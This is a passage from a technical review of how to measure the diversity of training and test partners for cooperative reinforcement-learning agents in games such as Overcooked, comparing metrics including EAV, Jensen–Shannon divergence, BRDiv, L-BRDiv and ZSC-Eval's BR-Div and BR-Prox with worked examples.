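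This is the best evidence that EAV measures what it is supposed to, because the number of agents stayed the same. It also shows why a single value is hard to interpret without a baseline. Agents with identical goals already scored 0.30, so reporting only the 0.37 could suggest that the mixed preferences had produced all of it. McKee and colleagues reported only EAV for these populations, not how well the agents played with unfamiliar partners.

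Madhushani, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment closer to the missing one in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained one population whose members had different social preferences and another of the same size whose members were all selfish. They then trained a new agent with each population and tested these agents with held-out partners. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent in the comparison to 1 for the best.

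| Game | Trained with selfish partners | Trained with mixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.856 | 0.876 |
| Chicken | 0.745 | 0.696 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.777 | 0.738 |
| Externality mushrooms | 0.612 | 0.619 |

In these games the players' interests partly conflict. Training with mixed partners helped a little in the stag hunt, where two players do best if both take a risk and cooperate. The selfish partners had all learned to play safe, so an agent that trained with them learned to play safe with everybody. The agent that trained with mixed partners learned to cooperate with those who cooperated. In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, the agent that trained with selfish partners did better. All the differences are small and each is based on three training runs, so the results mainly show that more diverse partners don't reliably produce a better agent.

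To check that the mixed partners were diverse, Madhushani and colleagues counted the resources each agent collected, which determine how cooperatively it plays in these games. They didn't use EAV for this check, and they explain that it is hard to define a measure that works in every game and captures only the differences that affect how a game unfolds.

Teiletche and colleagues found clearer benefits from variety. They kept the training set at eight partners and changed how many were distinct, filling the remaining places with duplicates. With more distinct partners, the set's diversity rose, and so did the agent's lowest reward with any held-out partner. Because the number of partners stayed the same, this is better evidence for the value of diversity than McKee and colleagues' experiment. But Teiletche and colleagues measured diversity by comparing written descriptions of the partners'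 strategies rather than their actions, because two agents can act differently while following the same strategy, so their result isn't evidence for EAV.

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tried several diversity measures in Overcooked and found that the diversity of the training population was not a good indicator of how well agents coordinated with new partners (in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Population size isn't a good indicator either. In *ZSC-Eval*, fictitious co-play and another method, neither of which explicitly promotes diversity, gained nothing when the number of training partners rose from 24 to 36.

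### The choice of states

EAV depends on which states are in the pool, so the same agents can get different values. Suppose population A's agents have an average distance of 0.6 in states from their own games and 0.2 in states from population B's games. If the developer compares A with B, half the pool comes from each, and A's EAV is 0.4. If the developer adds two more populations whose games resemble B's, A's EAV falls to 0.3.

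A shared pool of states is still the right choice for comparing populations, because if each population faced only states from its own games, a difference in EAV could come from either the agents or the situations. But EAV values from separate studies are comparable only if the studies used the same pool. The EAV for four HarvestPatch agents was 0.36 in the first experiment and 0.30 in the second. The two experiments used different levels and pools, so the difference doesn't show that training on more levels made agents more alike.

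A shared pool can also put agents into situations they never met in training. Bettini and colleagues try to avoid such situations when they compare robots, because a policy's behaviour may be undefined there. If population B leaves dishes all over the counters and population A never does, A's agents may respond to the mess in different, arbitrary ways. Their EAV would go up even though none of them had learned a new way to cook. The increase may be useful to know about if the partners will have to deal with messy kitchens, but a developer could mistake it for a variety of strategies.

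EAV is also harder to apply to agents with memory. McKee and colleagues' agents had a form of memory, but in the pseudocode the policy receives only the state and the level. Anyone testing such agents has to decide what an agent's memory should contain for an episode it may never have played. One option is to show it the recorded events up to the state being tested, but these may include actions it would never have taken.

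The pool also determines how much weight rare decisions get. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a state in Coordination Ring where a cook stands in the bottom left corner, facing up and holding an onion. Some agents in its training population tend to move up, which starts a clockwise circuit, while others tend to move right and go anticlockwise. If two agents always made opposite choices there but acted identically in every other state, and this state made up 2% of the pool, their EAV would be 0.02. A new partner might still need to know which way each agent would go.

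A developer can deal with some of this by calculating EAV separately for different kinds of states, such as those where two cooks are about to meet. Publishing the pool would also let other researchers run their own agents on the same states.

### Duplicates and the average over pairs

EAV can also change in misleading ways when agents join the population. Two agents that always choose opposite actions have an EAV of 1. If the population grows to eight agents, four of each kind, 16 of the 28 pairs combine opposite agents and have a distance of 1, while the other 12 combine identical agents and have a distance of 0. The EAV falls to 16/28, or about 0.57, even though the population still contains the same two behaviors.

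More generally, suppose $n$ agents form $k$ equally large groups, with a distance of 0 within each group and $x$ between groups. Bettini and colleagues show that the average over pairs is then

$$
x \, \frac{n(k-1)}{k(n-1)}.
$$

With two opposite groups, the average distance between pairs of agents falls from 1 towards 0.5 as the groups grow. Bettini and colleagues confirmed the pattern with trained robots that had to reach one of two destinations. The average distance was 1.49 with two robots, 0.98 with four, 0.85 with six and 0.81 with eight.

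They regard this as an advantage because they want to measure how much a team relies on several members doing the same job. The property is less helpful for choosing training partners. An agent that draws its partners at random will meet each of the two behaviours half the time, whether the set contains two partners or eight. Its practice is equally varied, but EAV is 1 for two partners and 0.57 for eight.

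Including each agent's pairing with itself would solve this problem. The average would then be 0.5 for both sets, which is also the chance that two random draws from either set would produce opposite partners. But this modified EAV would rise as the population grows even if every agent were equally different from every other, whereas the standard EAV would stay the same. The change would lower the Overcooked values from 0.15, 0.36 and 0.54 to about 0.08, 0.27 and 0.47.

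Adding a new kind of partner can lower EAV, just as adding a duplicate can. If a third agent joins the two opposite ones and chooses between their actions at random, its distance from each of them is 0.5, and EAV falls from 1 to 0.67. A developer trying to maximise EAV would leave this agent out, even though it behaves differently from the other two.

Adding a useless partner can raise EAV. Suppose two capable cooks are a distance of 0.1 apart, and the developer adds a cook who never moves and is 0.9 from both. EAV rises from 0.1 to 0.63. McKee and colleagues acknowledge that high diversity can include useless behaviour and that different actions sometimes lead to the same outcome. A developer should therefore check that the partners can play the game before counting their differences as an advantage.

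Some researchers report the smallest distance between any two agents instead of the average. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* does this for populations of eight agents, using another measure of the distance between probability distributions. Its own training population was about as diverse as those from fictitious co-play, with a slightly higher minimum in every kitchen. A minimum close to 0 means that at least two agents are nearly identical, which an average may not show. But the minimum can't distinguish eight copies of one agent from seven very different agents plus a copy of one of them, because it is 0 in both cases.

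Publishing the distance for every pair avoids choosing between the average and the minimum. Bettini and colleagues did this for four robots, three of which had the same destination. The distances among those three were about 0.12, and each was about 1.47 from the fourth. The average of all six distances is 0.79, which could also describe four robots that differ moderately from one another.

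## Measuring whether partners require different responses

Expected action variation (EAV) measures how differently partners act, but many of these differences don't matter to an agent working with those partners. If one cook carries an onion around the left of a table and another carries it around the right, an agent waiting by the pot can treat them the same. A developer choosing training partners needs to know whether an agent that works well with one partner would have to behave differently to work well with another.

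### Twenty states

In an example game, two players score 1 point if they finish at the same landmark, red or blue, and 0 otherwise. The game is so short that a player who waits to see where the other is going arrives too late. A developer compares two pairs of possible partners over a pool of 20 states. Each partner's action in a given state never changes.

In the "two routes" pair, both partners go to red. One follows the wall and the other cuts across the middle, so they act differently in 10 of the 20 states and their EAV is 0.50. An agent that goes to red scores 1 with either partner.

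In the "two goals" pair, the partners act identically in 19 of 20 states. In the other state, a fork in the path, one turns towards red and the other towards blue. Their EAV is only 1/20, or 0.05, but an agent that goes to red scores 1 with one partner and 0 with the other.

A developer who chose the pair with the higher EAV would end up with an agent that only ever goes to red. Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, use a similar example with two landmarks. They call a difference between partners superficial if the same best response deals with both. ("Ad hoc teamwork" is another name for cooperating with unfamiliar partners.)

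Whether a difference is superficial depends on the game as well as the partners. If the players had time to watch each other, an agent could follow its partner to either landmark, and that one policy would be a best response to all four partners.

### Other ways to compare actions

A common alternative to EAV is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. Entropy is 0 bits when the choice is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* calculates the divergence for a population of $N$ partners over a pool of states $S$ as

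$$
\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left[ H\bigl(\bar{\pi}(\cdot \mid s)\bigr) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} H\bigl(\pi_j(\cdot \mid s)\bigr) \right],
$$

where $H$ is entropy and $\bar{\pi}$ is the average of the partners' action probabilities. The bracket is the extra uncertainty about the next action that comes from not knowing which partner is playing.

The divergence handles some duplicates better than EAV does. Two partners who always choose opposite actions have a divergence of 1 bit and an EAV of 1. In a population with four of each, the divergence is still 1 bit, but EAV falls to 0.57. Because the divergence does not reveal that this population contains copies, the paper also reports the divergence between the two most similar partners.

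In Forced Coordination, the eight partners from a maximum-entropy population had an overall divergence of 0.200, but the closest two were 0.005 apart, so they were practically the same partner. The closest two CoMeDi partners in the same kitchen were 0.088 apart. Taking all five kitchens together, the paper's own population had the highest minimum distance between partners, at 0.089, although fictitious co-play had a higher minimum in three of the kitchens.

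The agent trained with the paper's own partners had the best average cross-play score, even though those partners had the lowest divergence of the four populations compared. Averaged over the kitchens, their divergence was 0.299, compared with 0.429 for CoMeDi's partners. That agent had also trained in many generated kitchens, which probably explains much of its success, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether diversity helps. Still, a developer couldn't have picked the best agent by looking at the divergence of its training partners.

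The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness as EAV in the 20-state example. For partners who never choose at random, the divergence is 1 bit in each state where a pair disagrees and 0 elsewhere, so the averages are again 0.50 and 0.05.

Comparing whole episodes instead of single actions still doesn't show whether partners require different responses. TrajeDi trains partners to have a high Jensen–Shannon divergence between their trajectories, the sequences of states and actions they produce. In the example, the two partners in each pair never produce the same trajectory, so both pairs get the maximum divergence of 1 bit. Any-Play, the method from Lucas and Allen, rewards partners when a classifier can tell from their behaviour which partner is playing. The classifier could easily distinguish the wall-follower from the partner that cuts across the middle, even though an agent doesn't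 need to.

### Determinants of behaviour features

Another approach describes each partner by a list of numbers, called features, such as how many onions it loads and how many soups it serves. The developer scales each list to length 1 and calculates the similarity between every two partners, $K_{ij} = \phi_i \cdot \phi_j$, where $\phi_i$ is partner $i$'s list. The diversity of the population is the determinant of the resulting matrix,

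$$
\text{diversity} = \det(K).
$$

For two partners with similarity $s$, this is $1 - s^2$. It is 1 if they have nothing in common and 0 if they are identical.

With three or more partners, the determinant can detect redundancy that a comparison of pairs would miss. Suppose one cook only loads onions, another only serves, and a third does both equally often. No two cooks are the same, but the determinant is 0 because the third cook's features are a combination of the other two's. Treating the third cook as redundant may be too strict, since an agent might need a different plan for a cook who does both jobs. A single duplicate also reduces the determinant to 0, however varied the other partners are.

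The result depends mainly on the choice of features. If the developer describes the partners in the 20-state example by their action in each state, the determinant is 0.75 for the two-routes pair and about 0.10 for the two-goals pair, even though only the two-goals pair requires different responses. If the only feature is the landmark that the partner reaches, the determinant is 0 for the two-routes pair and 1 for the two-goals pair. But to choose that feature, the developer must already know that the landmark matters and the route doesn't. *ZSC-Eval* avoids part of this difficulty by comparing the partners' best responses rather than the partners themselves.

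### Differences within a team

A measure can also compare the wrong agents for this purpose. Bettini and colleagues' System Neural Diversity, an average similar to EAV, compares members of one team who act together, to measure how far they divide the work among specialists.

System Neural Diversity measures how differently the members of a team behave from each other, so it doesn't show whether different teams require different responses from a new partner. Suppose ten training runs each produce a team of two cooks, one who loads onions and one who serves. Every team has high System Neural Diversity because its two cooks behave very differently from each other. But if all ten teams work the same way, an agent that takes over from the server will meet the same kind of loader every time. Now suppose each team consists of two identical cooks, and the ten teams follow ten different conventions.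 Every team has a System Neural Diversity of 0, although an agent that joined them would have to learn ten ways of working.

Researchers could use the same formula to compare possible partners by taking one cook from each team. As with other action-based measures, a large distance between two cooks would not show that they need different responses.

### Measuring incompatibility with BRDiv

Rahman, Fosong and colleagues measure differences between partners by their effect on returns. Their measure, Best-Response Diversity or BRDiv, starts with a best response to each of $K$ partners. The developer pairs every partner with every response and records the returns in a matrix, where $C_{ij}$ is the return of partner $i$ with the best response to partner $j$. The score is

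$$
\text{BRDiv} = \sum_i C_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} \bigl[ (C_{ii} - C_{ij}) + (C_{ii} - C_{ji}) \bigr].
$$

BRDiv is high when each partner does well with its own best response and badly with the other partners' best responses. It differs from *ZSC-Eval*'s BR-Div, which compares how the best responses behave.

For the two-routes pair, every entry in the matrix is 1, so BRDiv is 2. For the two-goals pair, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are 0, so BRDiv is 6. The table compares BRDiv with the other measures.

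| Measure | Two routes, same goal | Same route, two goals |
|---|---|---|
| EAV | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of actions (bits) | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence of trajectories (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Determinant, with actions as features | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Determinant, with the landmark as the feature | 0 | 1 |
| BRDiv | 2 | 6 |

BRDiv gets the order right without anyone specifying what matters, but it requires a trained best response for each partner, and a developer comparing ten partners has to fill in 100 entries. The score is also in units of reward and grows with the number of partners, so values from different games or populations of different sizes aren't comparable. The two-routes pair's score of 2 comes entirely from the partners' skill, since one response serves them both.

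Rahman and colleagues also used BRDiv as a training objective, generating partners and responses together to maximise it. They compared the resulting partners with those from TrajeDi, Any-Play and separate training runs with no reward for diversity. For each set of partners, they built an agent that works out which training partner a new partner resembles and plays the matching best response.

In Cooperative Reaching, two players on a 5 × 5 grid score when they meet in the same corner. Two corners are worth 1 point and the other two 0.75. One older method produced four partners, but several went to the same corner and two corners went unvisited. The BRDiv partners covered all four corners. In Level-Based Foraging, players have to collect three objects together, and the BRDiv partners learned to collect them in different orders. In both games, agents trained with BRDiv partners scored significantly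 higher with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with the alternatives.

Training sets with higher BRDiv scores tended to produce better agents. The correlation between the score and the agent's return with hand-written partners was 0.77 in Cooperative Reaching and 0.80 in Level-Based Foraging. This is more direct evidence than anyone has reported for EAV, but BRDiv includes the partners' skill, so some of the correlation may come from training with more capable partners. The correlation may also depend on how the agent was built. It chose from a library of learned best responses, so it was especially likely to benefit from partners that added new ones.

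BRDiv did worse in the third game, Simple Cooking, in which two chefs prepare a dish of tomatoes and carrots. The hand-written test partners could do only part of the job, such as preparing the ingredients, and agents trained with BRDiv's partners earned less with these test partners than agents from some other methods did. When paired with their best responses, BRDiv's partners finished the dish in 17 to 20 steps, Any-Play's took 30 to 35, and those from three versions of TrajeDi took between 53 and 233. Some of these slower partners kept putting an ingredient down and picking it up again, or stopped working. Rahman and colleagues think training with them taught the agent to finish the job alone.

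Rahman and colleagues argue that such weak partners are rare in many realistic applications. That may be true of software from competent developers, but it is harder to accept for people. In their own example of a casual football match, players who like the same position can range from beginners to professionals. BRDiv rewards partners for being good at the game, so it won't produce the beginners.

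### Covering every response

BRDiv has another problem, even when all the partners are skilled. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a set of policies that contains at least one best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some partner without a best response. In Cooperative Reaching, the minimum coverage set consists of four policies, one for each corner. An agent that can play all four, and can tell which one its partner requires, will do as well as possible with any partner.

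The aim is then to find training partners that together require every policy in this set. Maximising BRDiv doesn't always achieve that. In a weighted version of the corner game, the reward depends on where both players finish:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A partner who goes to C is best met at C, for 8 points, but an agent that goes to A or B still gets 6. Suppose a developer wants four training partners. With four partners, the BRDiv formula simplifies to seven times the sum of the diagonal entries, minus twice the sum of the others. If one partner goes to each corner, these sums are 36 and 48, so the score is

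$$
7 \times 36 - 2 \times 48 = 156.
$$

If two partners go to A and two go to B, both sums are 40, and the score is

$$
7 \times 40 - 2 \times 40 = 200.
$$

The set with duplicates scores higher, and changing the weight on incompatibility wouldn't reverse that, because this set has both the higher sum on the diagonal and the lower sum off it. An agent trained only for A and B would get 6 points instead of 8 with partners who go to C or D. If all four kinds were equally common, its average would be 8 instead of 9, which is a moderate loss.

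Rahman, Cui and Stone replaced the fixed weights with conditions. Their method, L-BRDiv, maximises the sum of the diagonal entries, provided that for every two partners $i$ and $j$,

$$
C_{ii} \ge C_{ij} + \tau \quad \text{and} \quad C_{ii} \ge C_{ji} + \tau,
$$

where $\tau$ is a small positive margin. Each partner must do better with its own response than with any other, and each response must do better with its own partner than with any other. The set with one partner per corner meets both conditions with 2 points to spare. The set with duplicates fails them, because the response to one partner who goes to A works equally well with the other. In practice, L-BRDiv adjusts a separate weight for each condition during training.

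In a simple repeated game with three policies in the minimum coverage set, L-BRDiv found all three, while BRDiv and LIPO, an earlier method that also rewards incompatibility, found two. In the weighted corner game, only L-BRDiv found all four. In Level-Based Foraging, where the objects can be collected in six orders, L-BRDiv found five in three runs and four in the fourth, more than either alternative. In all three games, agents trained with L-BRDiv's partners earned significantly more reward with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with the other methods' partners.

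In the unweighted corner game, all three methods found the full set, and BRDiv's agent did slightly better than L-BRDiv's. Some of the L-BRDiv and LIPO partners wandered away from their corner before going to it, which made the agents trained with them less decisive. The partners in a good training set therefore have to demonstrate their conventions clearly as well as cover every response.

These agents learned about a new partner from the rewards in earlier episodes with that partner, so the test was easier than having to coordinate in the first episode. The four games are also small enough for the researchers to know what the minimum coverage set should contain. Nobody knows this for Overcooked, and the developer must decide in advance how many partners to generate. The number of possible partner combinations also grows exponentially with team size.

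L-BRDiv's second condition also tends to exclude weak partners, as BRDiv's first term does. Suppose the best possible return with a slow cook is 40, and the agent that achieves it would earn 100 with a fast cook. The condition requires that agent to do better with the slow cook than with the fast one, so the two cooks can't be in the same set, even if the slow cook requires a different response.

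### Partners that sabotage strangers

Any method that rewards partners for doing badly with another partner's best response gives them a reason to fail on purpose. Suppose two cooks make soup in the same way, but one begins by stepping up and down and the other by stepping left and right. If its teammate doesn't make the same steps, each cook blocks the serving area for the rest of the game. Each earns 200 with its own best response and 0 with the other's. The matrix of these scores is the same as for two cooks with incompatible conventions for making soup, so BRDiv gives both pairs the same score.

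Screening partners for competence doesn't remove these saboteurs. Rahman and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues in *ROTATE*, count a partner as fair if some agent can reach a minimum return with it. The cook with the secret steps passes this test because an agent that knows the steps earns 200.

A partner that cooperates only after a specific sequence of actions is also hard to learn from. Rahman, Cui and Stone explain that the agent in training earns a good return only if it finds that sequence by chance while exploring. It usually earns nothing, regardless of how it handles the soup. If it does find the sequence, it has learned something that no other partner requires.

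Rahman, Cui and Stone still chose not to exclude self-sabotaging partners in general, because an agent might meet some after release. In the repeated game, however, they prevented sabotage by hiding the partner's actions, so that no player could recognise a stranger. Allowing saboteurs keeps the method general, but few people would ruin a shared task, such as cooking a meal, because a stranger missed a secret signal. A developer with a limited number of training partners would therefore probably do better to leave saboteurs out.

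*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, introduces CoMeDi, a method for generating different conventions. CoMeDi also includes episodes that mix self-play with cross-play, which makes it harder for a partner to tell from the state of the kitchen that it is playing with a stranger. A partner that responds to an unusual state with sabotage therefore risks hurting its own teammate.

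### Specialisation and overfitness

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2024), in *Diversity Is Not All You Need*, measure the problem of sabotage separately from diversity. They also add a third quality, specialisation. Their measures use one characteristic $x$ of each episode, which in their version of Overcooked is the recipe that the cooks complete. For a population of partners $\pi$, the measures are

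$$
\text{diversity} = H(x), \qquad \text{specialisation} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[H(x \mid \pi)\bigr], \qquad \text{overfitness} = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[R(\pi, g)\bigr].
$$

Diversity is the entropy of the recipes that the whole population makes. Specialisation reaches its maximum of 0 when each partner always makes the same recipe with its usual teammate. To measure overfitness, the researchers pair each partner with a "generalist" $g$, an agent that can already work with any reasonable partner, and record the success rate $R$.

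Suppose there are six recipes and that the generalist always succeeds unless its partner sabotages the game. The table shows the three measures for four invented populations, with entropy in bits.

| Population of six partners | Diversity | Specialisation | Overfitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist for each recipe | 2.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Six all-rounders who make every recipe equally often | 2.58 | −2.58 | 0 |
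| Six copies of one specialist | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One specialist for each recipe, all sabotaging strangers | 2.58 | 0 | 1 |

Three of these populations would have the same score if we measured only diversity. The sum of diversity and specialisation is the mutual information between partner and recipe, which measures how much we can learn about who was cooking from what they made. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mutual information between the partner and a single action in a given state.

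Charakorn and colleagues found that agents were less robust when their training partners were unspecialised or overfit. A likely reason is that an unspecialised partner will help with whatever recipe the agent starts, so the agent can settle on one or two and never learn the others. A specialist that makes only tomato soup forces the agent to learn that recipe. The measure can't distinguish an unspecialised partner that helps with the agent's chosen recipe from one that picks a recipe at random and sticks to it, although the second would make the agent practise all six.

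Charakorn and colleagues measured partners trained to do badly in cross-play and found them diverse and specialised but overfit. Mixing self-play with cross-play during training reduced the overfitting, but the partners could lose their specialisation. The researchers therefore trained new partners to work with the original ones. The new partners earn reward only for completing the task, so they learn to steer the originals towards cooperation and have no incentive to sabotage a partner. New partners that also learned by directly copying the originals' choices kept more of the originals' diversity. Agents trained with the new partners were more robust than those trained with the originals.

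The measures are easier to apply in this kitchen than elsewhere. The recipe is an obvious characteristic to choose, but two cooks who make the same soup can still walk around the counter in conflicting directions. Measuring overfitness also requires a capable generalist, which is what the developer is trying to build. If the generalist has a weakness, an honest partner who exposes it will look overfit.

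### Different partners who teach little

Partners can also differ greatly because none of them is competent. Suppose a developer creates each partner by assigning every state a fixed action, chosen at random from Overcooked's six. Two such partners agree in a sixth of the states on average, so their expected EAV is 5/6, or 0.83. The highest value McKee and colleagues found for trained partners in Overcooked was 0.54.

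These random partners would hardly ever deliver a soup, so an agent would do best to cook alone and stay out of their way. Nearly the same response would work with all of them, so practising with a hundred would teach the agent little more than practising with a few. BRDiv would correctly give them a low score. Teiletche and colleagues add that incoherent partners make the training signal noisy, and that the agent may learn to compensate for them in ways that are useless or harmful with realistic partners.

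Some weak partners are still useful in training. Strouse and colleagues found that fictitious co-play did much better when its training set included untrained and half-trained agents, and BRDiv's agents did poorly in Simple Cooking because they had trained only with experts. A few weak partners teach an agent to take over when nobody else is working, but the agent also needs stronger partners to learn to share the work.

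### How many different partners

Adding partners should help only if they require something new from the agent. *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared agents trained with 15, 30 or 45 partners for the same total amount of practice. Those trained with more partners cooperated better with unfamiliar ones. The researchers also sorted the available partners by behaviour and trained the agent with only the first half. In one game, each partner repeated a fixed sequence of five actions, so some sequences became common in training while others never appeared. The agent adapted less well to the partners in the other half.

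These results may be compatible with *ZSC-Eval*'s finding that fictitious co-play did not benefit from extra partners. Random draws from a large pool of different partners keep adding new behaviours, whereas further runs of one training program may produce partners that behave like the earlier ones.

The test in which Teiletche and colleagues replaced duplicate partners with distinct ones shows how quickly the gains can level off. They used 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct partners in Overcooked and repeated each condition five times with newly generated programs. Total training was the same in every condition, so agents with more distinct partners practiced less with each one.

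Agents trained with one or two distinct partners all earned about 0 with at least one of the four held-out partners. With three or more, the average reward with the worst partner rose to as much as 39, or nearly two soups. Adding the fourth distinct partner raised the average reward over all held-out partners by 34%, and adding more made little difference. The training set's diversity also rose, from 0 with one distinct partner to 0.51 with four, and then levelled off.

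Teiletche and colleagues explain that a larger set of training partners is more likely to include one who resembles the unfamiliar partner. This is plausible, but the benefit may then come from adding one particular partner rather than from diversity itself. Two of the held-out cooks only serve, so an agent needs at least one training partner who leaves the onions to it. A set's diversity does not determine whether it includes such a partner. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to vary the partners' diversity while keeping their number fixed.

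The diversity score in this test also depends on what the partners were supposed to do, because it is the average distance between numerical representations of their written descriptions. The model that wrote the partner programs judged that they followed their descriptions in only 63% of Overcooked episodes. The figure was 41% for partners trained with rewards that a language model wrote from the same descriptions. Both sets of partners would get the same diversity score, although agents trained with the programs earned more reward with held-out partners in all four games.

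More varied descriptions can be lower in quality. The researchers had a language model grade the quality of sets of 30 descriptions, with up to 15 points for realism, relevance and detail. Descriptions written independently of one another scored 14.45 for quality and 0.446 for diversity, while PopGen's scored 12.74 and 0.728. Generating many candidates and keeping the best prevented only some of the loss in quality.

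## Choosing test partners and scoring against the best response

Test partners, like training partners, should call for different responses, because partners that all call for the same response repeat the same test. The evaluator also needs a way to compare scores from partners with different abilities. *ZSC-Eval* addresses both problems. The evaluator trains many partners with different preferences, trains an approximate best response to each, and keeps the partners whose best responses differ most. The agent's score with a partner is the agent's return divided by the best response's return with that partner.

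### Partners with preferences

The researchers begin with a list of events. In Overcooked these include taking a dish, putting an ingredient in a pot and standing still. They then give each partner its own reward function,

$$
r_w(s,a) \;=\; r(s,a) + \sum_j w_j\, \phi_j(s,a),
$$

where $r$ is the ordinary game reward, $\phi_j$ is 1 if event $j$ has just happened and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. At most three of the weights can differ from zero, and none can go beyond 20 in either direction. Taking a dish from the dispenser, for example, can be worth −20, 0 or 10 points. A partner who loses 20 points each time will leave the dishes to its teammate.

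Each candidate partner trains with one teammate. The partner learns to maximise its own reward function while the teammate learns to maximise the ordinary game reward, so the teammate becomes an approximate best response to the partner. The researchers generated up to 194 candidates per layout and discarded any that couldn't complete a delivery with their best response.

Each partner's reward function includes the game reward to discourage sabotage, but this protection is weak for some partners. The function can count the game reward at a tenth of its value, which makes a delivered soup worth 2 points. If that partner also gets 10 points for each dish it takes, it earns more by covering the counters with dishes than by cooking.

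### Selecting partners by their best responses

To compare the best responses, the researchers count how often each event happens in a best response's episodes. Best-response diversity (BR-Div) is the determinant from the previous section, applied to these raw counts instead of to scaled features of the partners. If $\theta_i$ is the list of counts for the best response to partner $i$, then for two partners

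$$
\text{BR-Div} \;=\; \det\begin{pmatrix} \theta_1\cdot\theta_1 & \theta_1\cdot\theta_2 \\ \theta_1\cdot\theta_2 & \theta_2\cdot\theta_2 \end{pmatrix} \;=\; (\theta_1\cdot\theta_1)(\theta_2\cdot\theta_2) - (\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2 .
$$

Suppose the only events are loading an onion and serving a soup. One partner only serves, so its best response loads 12 onions and serves nothing, which gives counts of (12, 0). Another partner only loads, and its best response has counts of (0, 4). The pair's BR-Div is 144 × 16 − 0 = 2,304. If the second partner instead also only serves but takes a different route, both best responses have counts of (12, 0) and BR-Div is 144 × 144 − 144² = 0. If the second partner shares both jobs and its best response has counts of (6, 2), BR-Div is 144 × 40 − 72² = 576.

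There are more than 10¹⁶ ways to choose 10 partners from 194 candidates, too many to check. The researchers repeatedly run a sampling method that favours sets with large determinants, and keep the best set they find.

They also tried selecting partners by the partners' own event counts. In a test with 176 candidates in Coordination Ring, selecting by best responses instead produced sets with more diverse best responses. The method maximises that diversity, so the result mainly confirms that the search works. Recordings of the selected partners are better evidence. They show that partners chosen by BR-Div used the counters more often and behaved in more varied ways.

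Like the choice of partner features, the choice of events matters a great deal. The Overcooked list includes movement but not its direction. In Coordination Ring, the best response to a cook who circles clockwise may load and serve exactly as much as the best response to one who circles anticlockwise. BR-Div would then be 0, and the procedure would not favor keeping both cooks, even though Carroll and colleagues' agents failed because of this same clash in direction.

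The determinant is also 0 for any set with more partners than events, however different the partners are. The researchers found that diversity rose and then fell as they added partners, and they suggest that the larger sets contained correlated best responses. They warn that only sets of the same size are comparable.

BR-Div can also exaggerate differences, because a partner may have several equally good best responses. Suppose two partners are copies of an all-rounder that does whatever its teammate leaves undone. If training happens to give one copy a best response that only loads and the other a best response that only serves, BR-Div is again 2,304. An evaluator can detect this by swapping the best responses and comparing the returns, as BRDiv does.

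*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training and testing cooperative agents, includes this check. Its developers paired every test partner with every best response and found that most partners did better with their own. They point out that this result can mislead, because a brittle best response may fail with a partner that behaves almost identically to its own. So they also trained a classifier to recognise each pair from recordings of its play, and the pairs were mostly easy to tell apart.

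Finally, ZSC-Eval adds less skilled partners. For each selected partner, the researchers look for an earlier saved version that earns about half as much with the same best response. They then train approximate best responses for the full set. Most Overcooked layouts have 20 test partners, and two have 30. Each agent being tested plays 50 episodes with each partner.

### Best-response proximity

Best-response proximity (BR-Prox) puts the returns with different partners on a common scale. For a two-player game with a set of test partners $P$,

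$$
\text{BR-Prox}(\pi^{\text{ego}}) \;=\; \operatorname*{Aggr}_{i \in P}\; \frac{J(\pi^{\text{ego}}, \pi_i)}{J(\widehat{BR}(\pi_i), \pi_i)} ,
$$

where $J$ is the expected return, $\widehat{BR}(\pi_i)$ is the approximate best response to partner $i$, and Aggr is a way of combining the ratios, such as the mean. A ratio of 1 means that the agent did as well as the best response.

Suppose best responses earn 200 with partner A and 40 with partner B. Agents P and Q have the following results.

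| | Return with A | Return with B | Average return | Ratio with A | Ratio with B | Mean BR-Prox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 100 | 36 | 68 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Agent Q | 130 | 6 | 68 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The average return doesn't distinguish P from Q. P has the higher mean BR-Prox because Q achieves less than half of the return possible with B. An extra soup per game with B raises the mean BR-Prox by 0.25, compared with 0.05 for an extra soup with A.

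Whether B's soups should count five times as much depends on what the evaluator values. For an evaluator who cares about the total amount of soup, P and Q are equally good. Q is better for an evaluator who wants to minimise the largest regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best response. Both agents have an average regret of 52, but P's largest regret is 100 and Q's is 70. BR-Prox suits an evaluator who wants every partner, including slow ones, to get a similar share of what is possible with them.

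The ratio can overstate an agent's contribution because it includes reward the partner would have earned alone. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can make soup alone. If a partner earns 100 without help and 200 with its best response, an agent that stands still gets a ratio of 0.5. An evaluator could correct for this by subtracting what the partner earns with an idle teammate from both the agent's return and the best response's return before dividing.

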